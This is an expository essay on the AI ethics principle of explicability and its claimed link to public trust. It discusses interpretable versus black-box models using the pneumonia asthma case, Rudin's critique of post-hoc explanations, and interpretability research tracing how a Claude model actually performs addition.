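# The principle of explicability in AI: asking how a system works, and what the answer does for public trust

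## What the principle of explicability says and where it came from

Explicability is the principle in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) that people should be able to find out how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) proposed adding it to four older principles from medical ethics. Within a month, an expert group advising the European Commission had put it into draft guidelines, which influenced the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards.

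Supporters of the principle usually give a practical reason for it as well as the moral one. They argue that people will trust an AI system more readily if they can understand how it works. Evidence can count against this claim because it is about how people react. The claim is also vague, because "explain" and "trust" each have several meanings in this literature.

### Six lists of principles and a gap

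By early 2018 many organisations had published principles for AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, an initiative of the European body Atomium-EISMD. The committee looked for what six existing lists had in common instead of writing another from scratch. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a 2017 conference, and the Montreal Declaration came out of a university forum. *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, drew on 250 contributors. Two lists came from public bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, and a committee of the UK House of Lords. The sixth list was the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies that build AI, academics and civil society groups.

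The six lists yielded 47 principles, though the count is slightly uncertain. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, explain in a note that they left out the five Asilomar principles about research practice and kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. The EU experts who later drew on the same survey put the total at 45. The exact total matters little, because the committee was interested in the overlap, which they showed by sorting the 47 under the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use.

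Beneficence means doing good, which the AI lists describe as well-being, the common good or, most broadly, a liveable planet. Non-maleficence means doing no harm. The drafters worried most about privacy, but also about misuse such as an AI arms race. Autonomy is the right to make one's own decisions, such as whether to accept or refuse medical treatment. Because people willingly hand over some decisions to AI, Floridi and colleagues recast autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the harms, including those from discrimination.

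The committee found the gap when it took the medical analogy further. In a hospital it is clear who prescribes the treatment and who receives it. The committee asked whether people living with AI are the doctor or the patient, and answered that they could be either, depending on who "we" are. A small fraction of humanity designs systems that are changing the lives of nearly everyone else, and the workings of those systems are "often invisible or unintelligible to all but (at best) the most expert observers". None of the four medical principles deals with that, so the committee added a fifth.

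Floridi and colleagues find the same concern in all six lists, under other names. The Asilomar list uses "transparency", the House of Lords list "intelligibility", the Partnership's list "understandable and interpretable", and the IEEE's list both "transparency" and "accountability". For the European Group on Ethics, the 2018 paper gives "accountability" and the 2019 paper "transparency". Floridi and colleagues quote no term for the concern from the Montreal Declaration. The six groups therefore agreed that systems nobody can follow are a problem. It is less clear whether they agreed on the remedy, since explaining a system is different from holding someone responsible for it.

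### Two questions under one word

Floridi and colleagues' principle of explicability has two parts. The first, intelligibility, is epistemological (it concerns knowledge) and requires an answer to "how does it work?" The second, accountability, is ethical and requires an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" Either can exist without the other. A bank may name the director responsible for its lending software even though no one there can explain why the software turned down a particular customer. Or it may publish a clear lending formula for which no one will take responsibility.

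Floridi and Cowls want AI to be intelligible both to experts, such as engineers and product designers, and to non-experts, such as patients and business customers. An explanation that satisfies the engineer may be useless to the customer. The loan officer who uses the software's output to decide is somewhere between the two groups. The officer (the decision-maker) needs an explanation to judge when to overrule the software. The applicant (the decision-recipient) wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what would change it.

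The committee presented explicability as a way to make the other four principles workable, not as something good in itself. The bank's software can illustrate how intelligibility is supposed to do this for each principle.

Beneficence and non-maleficence require the bank to do good with its software and avoid doing harm, so somebody has to find out what good or harm the software is doing and, as Floridi and colleagues add, "in which ways". Counting repaid and defaulted loans can answer part of this without anyone examining how the software works, but finding out "in which ways" takes more. A model could be profitable overall and still turn away sound borrowers from one district, and to trace that harm to its source someone has to know what the model bases its decisions on.

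Autonomy involves a different kind of knowledge. When a bank lets software approve loans, it decides who should decide, and that decision is informed only if the bank knows how the software would act in its place. Similarly, a manager who delegates to a colleague needs some idea of how the colleague handles awkward cases.

Explicability supports justice less directly, through accountability. If the software wrongly refuses someone, somebody ought to answer for it, but the fault may lie with the firm that supplied faulty data, with the developers, or with the bank for using the model on customers it did not suit. To decide who is responsible, an investigator needs some understanding of why the software refused that person. The committee's policy recommendations also put explanation first. The committee calls for a framework under which individuals can obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation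 of the decision-making process", and it expects its proposed compensation schemes to depend on that framework.

Critics later turned this supporting role into an objection, asking why a principle that only serves four others should count as a fifth.

### The claim about trust, and its European origin

When introducing their recommendations, Floridi and colleagues call explicability "a critical tool to build public trust in, and understanding of, the technology". They cite no study for this. Elsewhere in the paper they give a broader account of trust, in which public acceptance of AI will depend on engaging the public in its development, on openness about how systems operate, and on regulation and redress that people can understand and use. They also give fostering public trust as the reason for recommending a redress mechanism. This makes the claim about explicability harder to test. If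 people came to trust a well-explained system that also had an ombudsperson and compulsory liability insurance (the committee suggests both), it would be hard to tell how much of that trust came from the explanation.

The committee adds the qualification that "different cultural frameworks inform attitudes to new technology" and that their document "represents a European approach", which they mean to complement others. Floridi and Cowls note that each of the six lists came from either an initiative with global scope or a western liberal democracy, and that the framework would benefit from perspectives from regions their sample left out or barely covered, especially China. But they reject the suggestion that ethics is Europe's special contribution to AI, and hold that every company, agency and university working on AI should follow a framework like theirs, broadened to include more perspectives.

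Those two positions are compatible, but there is some tension between them. If culture shapes attitudes to technology, it may also shape what people count as a good explanation, and whether getting one makes them more trusting. In that case, organisations anywhere could adopt the principle, but the promised increase in trust might occur only in Europe.

### How the European Union's experts put it

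By then the European Commission had asked a group of 52 experts, including Floridi, to write ethics guidelines for AI. This High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted all five principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) and credited AI4People with proposing and justifying them. The group glossed explicability as "Operate transparently" and asked for both technical transparency, at a level suited to people with different degrees of expertise, and transparency about the business, so that people know what the developers and operators of a system intend. It also made explicability a precondition of informed consent. In a footnote, the group credited AI4People with a concept that joins "intelligibility" and "explainability", although AI4People had joined intelligibility and accountability.

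After a public consultation that brought in more than 500 comments, the group presented its final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. The experts call explicability crucial for building and maintaining users' trust in AI systems. They want the processes around a system to be transparent, its operators to be open about its capabilities and purpose, and its decisions to be explainable, to the extent possible, to the people they affect directly or indirectly. They argue that without such information nobody can properly contest a decision.

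The group accepts that people cannot always explain why a model has produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these "black box" systems, it names traceability, auditability and transparent communication about what the system can do as substitutes, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, so a system that recommends medical treatment needs more than one that recommends songs.

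At the bank, traceability would mean keeping records of the data, the software version and the steps behind each decision, so that someone could retrace them. Auditability would let an examiner inspect the algorithms, the data and the design process. Communication about capabilities would mean telling customers what the software is for and how often it makes mistakes. A refused applicant could learn a good deal about the software from these measures, but not why it refused her. Under the 2019 wording, an organisation can therefore satisfy the principle without explaining how the system reached a particular decision. This is a large concession, and it applies to the same opaque systems that prompted the principle.

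When the experts turned principles into seven practical requirements, they separated the two halves of explicability again, making transparency one requirement and accountability another. Under transparency, they ask for explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned". The OECD also lists accountability separately from *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. None of this gives anyone a legal right to an explanation, which is a matter for legislation and the courts.

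### What there is to explain in a trained model

Most of the systems in this debate are trained models. In ordinary programming a person writes the rules. In machine learning the developers choose a general form of calculation that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers by working through examples. Imagine a very small lending model:

score = a × income (in thousands) + b × number of missed payments

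Before training, a and b are arbitrary. The procedure runs through records of past loans, compares the model's scores with what the borrowers did, and adjusts a and b in small steps to reduce the errors. Suppose training ends with a = 0.5 and b = −2, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant who earns 30 thousand and has missed four payments scores 15 − 8 = 7, so the bank turns her down.

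The formula and the cut-off explain the system as a whole, since they apply to every applicant. The explanation for this single decision is that her missed payments took eight points off her score and put her below the cut-off. She might find a counterfactual explanation more useful still, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. If she had missed only two payments, she would have scored 11 and got the loan. She can act on that without seeing the formula, but she can't learn from it how the bank treats other people or whether missed payments deserve so much weight.

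A model with two parameters can be explained in both ways with one line of arithmetic. A large language model has billions of parameters, and someone who read them all would learn almost nothing about why it wrote what it did. Developers therefore often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterward without simplifying the model. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, but it can be persuasive without being faithful. Interpretability research takes a more direct approach by studying what happens inside the trained model.

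A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow how it works, and size is only one cause. If the bank keeps its small formula secret, the model is opaque to the applicant, though the bank's engineers understand it. The formula can also be opaque to someone who can see it but lacks the training to follow it.

Writers on AI use several related terms inconsistently. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, distinguishes two meanings of "transparency": an object is transparent if one can see through it, and a process is transparent if it is open to inspection. The first meaning corresponds to interpretability, the ability to know how and why a model behaved as it did in a specific context. The second has more to do with whether people can justify how they built the system and the result it gave. "Explainability", which the High-Level Expert Group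 on AI calls the usual term in the literature, generally means that someone can give an account of the output that a person can follow, often after the fact. Explicability is broader than any of these because it includes the question of responsibility. Intelligibility leaves that question out but still requires more than openness, since a company could publish every parameter of its model without helping the public understand it.

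### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* shows, but most distinguish it from mere reliance. The usual starting point is Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. After someone poisons food on the shelves of a local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he is worried about his profits, but they trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will rather than on their habits, fears or self-interest. Kant's neighbours used his regular routine as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

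Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and adds that A usually trusts B with some particular thing that A cares about. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well, because nobody entrusted her with the decorating. Similarly, a patient might be content to let an AI system read a scan but not choose the treatment, so asking whether the patient trusts the system is incomplete without specifying the task.

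The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust states that "reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust", though it notes some resistance to the idea. By that standard, people may be unable to trust an AI system. A lending model is more like Kant's routine than like the shopkeeper. It can be wrong, but it is hard to see how it could betray anyone, whereas the bank that runs it certainly could. A looser definition, which fits the way people talk about AI, is that trust means relying on someone or something while expecting it to take one's interests into account. This definition covers institutions and leaves open whether people are mistaken to extend trust to software. Someone who tells a researcher that she trusts a medical AI may be thinking of the program, the hospital or the regulator.

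Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of whoever is trusted. The philosopher Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, defines trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that the other person is counting on you. Reliability is not enough. People can learn how a river behaves and control it with embankments, but the river cannot take into account that a farmer depends on it. Anticipating each other's actions is not enough either. Share traders each guess what the rest will do, but none of them acts as he does because another trader is depending on him.

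Jones is writing about people, but when the definition is applied to AI, it implies that an account of how a model works can be good evidence of the model's competence but is poor evidence of responsiveness. A model may give accurate scores without anyone at the bank caring what happens to the applicants. To find out whether anyone cares, people have to look at how the bank behaves when they complain, and there they may learn more by asking who is responsible than by asking how the model works.

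In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) reviewed roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines and found that their drafters easily conflated trust with trustworthiness, as if people would necessarily trust a system that deserved it. People decide for themselves whether to trust a system, and they can misjudge whether it deserves their trust. For example, a human-sounding voice makes a virtual assistant easier to trust but has no bearing on whether anyone should trust it.

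Reinhardt also draws on a sociological account in which people rely on trust when a situation is too complex to understand. On that account, transparency reduces the need for trust, because a person who knew all the inner workings of a system would know what it does. This is in tension with the idea that explicability can be used to build trust. In practice, hardly anyone will understand a system that completely, and how a partial explanation affects trust is much harder to predict by reasoning alone.

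"Building trust" is also ambiguous. It can mean getting more people to trust AI, or helping them towards warranted trust, which they hold for good reasons and place in something trustworthy. For a good system, the two aims largely coincide. But suppose the bank's model really does turn away sound borrowers from one district, and the bank explains this clearly and truthfully. People ought to trust the model less afterwards. Anyone who judged the explanation by how many people trust the model would call it a failure, even though it gave people the information they needed.

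## A pneumonia risk model: why machine learning is hard to explain

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Its models predicted each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that decision and analyze the same records with a model that people can read.

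### The asthma rule

Another method in the project learned if-then rules from patients' records. The rules predicted less accurately than the neural networks, but anyone could read them. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics this treatment.

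Accuracy tests could not have caught this. Developers normally test a model on patients whose records they kept out of training, but here the asthma patients in the test group had received the same intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore have done better on the test.

Because a weaker method had learned the asthma rule from the same data, the researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned it too, though nobody found it inside one. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they worried more about similar patterns that no one had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned to send them home. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. It too had learned that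 asthma lowers risk, but someone could correct that by changing one number.

The researchers gave up some accuracy by choosing logistic regression over neural networks. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the networks led by about 0.02.

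Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to that second dataset. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and contains 46 facts about each patient, from age and blood pressure to X-ray findings. They trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | No |
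| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | Yes |

The comparison includes no neural network. If the old networks kept their lead of about 0.02, they would score near 0.86. Caruana described the new model as equally accurate in a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

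An additive model works out a separate score for each input and adds the scores up:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that training fits to the data, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The baseline here is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being over 85 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, whose other inputs leave the score unchanged, scores at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85. The formula 1 / (1 + e^0.85) converts −0.85 into a risk of about 30%.

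This model showed the asthma pattern as a graph on which asthma lowered the score. Doctors could delete the graph, or redraw it so that asthma raised the score, without changing the rest of the model. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s project had missed both. A gap in the heart rate graph showed that the data had no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

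The graphs showed that the model treated asthma as protective, but recognising the danger took medical knowledge about the intensive care that asthma patients received. Other features of the graphs remain puzzling. Predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67, which Caruana and colleagues think may reflect retirement and health insurance, and again at 86, which may reflect how doctors treat very old patients or may be an artefact of the model. An answer to "how does it work?" can therefore leave people unsure whether the model is right. In the asthma case, the answer gave doctors good reason to trust the unrepaired model less, although its test scores were excellent.

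### Three causes of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity by cause. The first comes from secrecy and the second from a lack of technical training, and either can hide even the bank's small lending formula. The third comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human reasoning.

COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is an example of secrecy. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, judging by its documentation, people could understand COMPAS if the company released it. Caruana and colleagues drew graphs even for yes-or-no inputs such as asthma, where one number would have been enough, partly to help users who are less comfortable with numbers. Disclosure can end secrecy, and teaching or better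 presentation can help people who lack training.

Neither would have helped with the pneumonia networks. The researchers had built the networks and could see every parameter, but the mismatch affects experts too.

One source of the mismatch is interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but for patients with cancer it is highest among the youngest and then declines. Separate effects for age and cancer can't describe this pattern. A doctor can take in a single interaction from a coloured chart, but the number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Forty inputs form 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and 91,390 groups of four. At one minute each, the pairs would take 13 hours to check and the triples more than four working weeks.

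Most of these combinations will not matter, but a neural network can use any of them, and many at once, each to a small degree. Training does not favour the ones a doctor would recognise or have a word for. A language model is even harder to follow because it has no short list of named inputs.

### Restricting the model or explaining it afterwards

One way researchers have responded is to build models that people can read. Caruana and colleagues did this by limiting how their model could combine its 46 inputs. Of the 1,035 possible pairs, they let it use only the ten most useful, and they allowed no triples.

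They can instead leave the model as it is and use a post-hoc explanation. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) describes how the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, probe a model with altered inputs without looking inside it. LIME makes many altered copies of one patient's record, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. SHAP uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. Both methods are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the prediction.

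Suppose a model uses two factors, A and B, to predict a patient's risk of death. With neither factor the predicted risk is 10%, with only A it is 20%, with only B it is 14%, and with both it is 40%. For a patient with both, how much of the rise from 10% to 40% is due to each factor?

The Shapley method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
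|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

A gets 18 and B gets 12, which together make up the whole rise of 30. The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't show the interaction between A and B, which is the most important thing about this model. Alone, A adds 10 and B adds 4, so without any interaction a patient with both would be at 24, but the model predicts 40. The remaining 16 arises only when the factors occur together, and the Shapley method splits it evenly, adding 8 to each.

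A different model could predict 10 with neither factor, 28 with A, 22 with B and 40 with both. This model has no interaction between the factors, but its Shapley values for the same patient are also 18 and 12. Suppose a doctor wants to know how the prediction would change if the patient did not have B. The value of 12 suggests a fall from 40 to 28. That is correct for the second model, but in the first the prediction would fall to 20. The doctor cannot tell from the Shapley values which model the hospital is using.

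Some versions of SHAP report interactions between pairs of inputs separately, but with 40 inputs that means up to 780 extra numbers. Forty inputs also have over a trillion possible combinations, so in general SHAP has to estimate its values from a sample of them. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP replaces the inputs it leaves out with values from other people's records, which can produce combinations of values that no real patient could have.

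### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build readable models instead. Her central argument is that if an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, it would *be* the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person receiving it can't tell whether their case is one of them.

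Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may misdescribe how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculates from the other two. An explanation that a defendant's score was high because of race might therefore be false.

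Her other arguments are practical. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could see the formula would know to allow for that. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A model with three inputs would leave far fewer chances for error.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought larger gains. She also offers a three-rule model for rearrest, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23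 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were about the same as those of COMPAS.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies can't easily make money from three rules that anyone can copy. She also allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not come across one.

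People who cannot trust an explanation of a black box may still have other grounds for trusting the black box, such as a long record of correct predictions. Rudin's argument about faithfulness overlooks this when it concludes that they cannot trust the black box either. Whether accuracy alone is enough to justify using a system is a separate dispute. The asthma rule is a good reason for caution, because in that case the record of correct predictions was misleading.

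### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Recent evidence from tabular data mostly supports Rudin's view. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. It found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability after 68,500 runs.

A medical study from September 2026 is closer to the pneumonia case. For *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. All ten reached an AUC of about 0.89. But two of the inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, partly revealed the answer because, like the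 asthma records, they reflected what doctors already knew or had done. Without these two inputs, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05. The additive model then scored 0.8430, and the best of the ten, a large pretrained neural network, scored 0.8440. The network took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

Public leaderboards give a different impression. Neural networks and combinations of boosted trees held the top places in *TabArena* (2025), a continuing comparison of methods for tabular data. By November 2026, neural networks pretrained on many other tables had taken the lead, according to the results for 99 methods on 51 datasets in *TabAbax* (2026). These networks are opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of one well-known family of them, notes that little is known about how they compute their predictions.

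But the leaderboard ranks methods by Elo scores, as in chess. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that these scores are calculated from pairwise comparisons. A method that beat its rival by a thousandth on every dataset would score far above it. A hospital would want to know the size of the difference, which an Elo score does not measure.

The difference can be large when interactions matter. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that an additive model's typical error on bicycle hire records fell from 99.8 with single inputs only to 49.4 when it could also use pairs. Pairs presumably help because the number of bicycles people hire at a given hour depends on whether it is a working day. A model limited to pairs would do poorly on a task that depended as heavily on triples, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) warns that additive models lose accuracy where complex interactions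 dominate.

It is hard to know in advance which tasks those are. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They could tell fairly well from a dataset's features which method would perform best when the task was to predict a quantity, but not when it was to sort cases into two classes, such as patients who die and patients who survive. They also found that methods which search for the simplest possible model take significantly longer to train, as Rudin had conceded.

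### Readable to whom?

A second reply to Rudin is that "readable" models are often hard to read. Koike argues that the curves and charts in modern additive models are so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. His alternative limits each chart to a single smooth hill or valley and uses at most 15 of them. On the bicycle data its error was 66.0, better than the additive model without pairs but clearly worse than the one with them. So even among models designed to be readable, choosing one that people can read in practice can mean accepting lower accuracy, which is the trade-off Rudin calls a myth.

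Caruana and colleagues met the same difficulty with a larger hospital dataset, which they used to build a model with 4,456 terms that predicts which patients will have to return within 30 days. They call the model intelligible, and every term can be inspected, but to show how it works they displayed the six largest terms for each of three patients. A doctor who sees such a list is in much the same position as one who sees the largest SHAP values, except that the listed numbers are the ones the model actually added.

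Sokol and Vogt object that readability by design has no agreed definition and depends on who is looking. A model that follows the structure of a field may be clear to a specialist but unintelligible to everyone else. Even a specialist sees only one of many possible models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can display quite different patterns. The graph faithfully describes the model the hospital chose, but an equally accurate model might have shown the doctor a different pattern.

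Repairing a model does not always require reading it, either. With a single cut-off, the additive model in the heart attack study detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues edited its graphs and reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Standard corrections to an opaque model worked just as well. Anyone who compared the results for men and women could find this fault. A readable model has a clearer advantage with faults that the results do not reveal, such as the asthma rule.

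### How reliable are post-hoc explanations?

Post-hoc explanations are usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got round this by applying SHAP and LIME to their additive model, whose workings they could read directly. They compared each method's ranking of the inputs by importance with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, while LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. They say that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important inputs, although the overlap they report works out at about six correct out of ten. Either way, a doctor who relied on LIME would be wrong about several of the main factors.

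Explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scores the robustness of explanations of a neural network trained on US census data, counting anything below 50 as highly unstable. LIME scored 18 and SHAP 14. DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through the network's layers instead of treating the network as a black box, scored 85. The problem may therefore lie more with particular methods than with post-hoc explanation in general.

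Someone could also deliberately exploit these methods. LIME and SHAP both test the model on artificial cases, some of which look nothing like real people. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers used this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. A lender could, for example, build a model that discriminates against real applicants but makes fair decisions whenever the input looks artificial. An auditor who relied on SHAP would then miss the discrimination.

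*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP can give different explanations for models that make the same predictions. This finding is less damaging, because two models may reach the same prediction in different ways, and their explanations ought then to differ. It would be a mistake, though, to read either explanation as an account of what causes pneumonia deaths or loan defaults. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own graphs, which show correlations and would change if someone added or removed an input.

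How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the explanation is for. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. She says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. SHAP might well have exposed the asthma rule too, by showing negative values for asthma in patient after patient. A developer looking for suspicious patterns can tolerate some false leads because the next step is to investigate them. A defendant who receives one explanation of one score has no such next step, so an error rate of one in ten is serious.

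The most accurate models on the leaderboards also depend most on these post-hoc methods. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) marked down TabPFN v2, one of the pretrained networks, after four papers found that it is not interpretable on its own and can be explained only with post-hoc tools.

Rudin suggests two rules for such cases. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. The findings of Billa and colleagues support starting with the weaker rule, because for many tasks the only way to learn how much less accurate a readable model would be is to build several. The stricter rule also needs a definition of "equally well". In the heart attack study,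 the pretrained network scored 0.001 higher. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided beforehand to ignore any difference below 0.005, but a hospital might reasonably choose another figure, depending on how many patients the difference would affect.

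## A language model asked how it added two numbers

Caruana and colleagues had to build a special kind of model before doctors could see where its predictions came from, but anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer. Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It wrote 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

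The reply describes addition as schools teach it, and a child could follow it, but it does not match what went on inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculation and found two parallel routes, neither of which has a step for carrying the 1. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and determined that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

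### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Much of this computation happens in neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives into a single output number, its activation. A strong activation usually means the neuron has detected a pattern in the text. Separate components, called attention layers, move information between token positions.

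Lindsey and colleagues trained a second, more readable model to stand in for the neurons, because a typical neuron seemed to do several unrelated things. The second model has 30 million units called features. Only a small share are active at any time, and a feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

To find out what the features did in arithmetic, the researchers ran 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. A feature that detects sums near 92 shows up on such a grid as a diagonal band, and one that detects a 6 and a 9 in the last place shows up as evenly spaced dots. Then they took 36 + 59 and worked out how strongly each active feature pushed the other features, and the final answer, up or down. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, which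 left a diagram with two main routes:

| Route | First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something that ends in 9 | Something that ends in 6 plus something that ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The second step of the last-digit route works like looking up an entry in a memorised table, much as many people know from memory that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

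The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers test such hypotheses by changing features inside Claude. When they gave Claude a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin, and the diagram showed a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the ones for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

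The researchers tested the 6 + 9 feature on a citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so Claude could work out the year of the volume, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as the sum of 9 and 9.

The researchers traced both the bare sum and the sum in conversation, and found the same features active in each. This suggests that Claude used the two routes in conversation too, rather than the school method.

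### What the tracing leaves out

The stand-in does not reproduce Claude exactly. The researchers record the difference in each diagram as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also take the attention layers as given, so a diagram can show what information the model used without showing why the model retrieved it. In one of their examples, where Claude gives the opposite of the French word for "small", an important interaction seems to work through attention, and the diagram does not show it.

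Lindsey and colleagues say the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In the *Polymer* case, for example, the researchers do not know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

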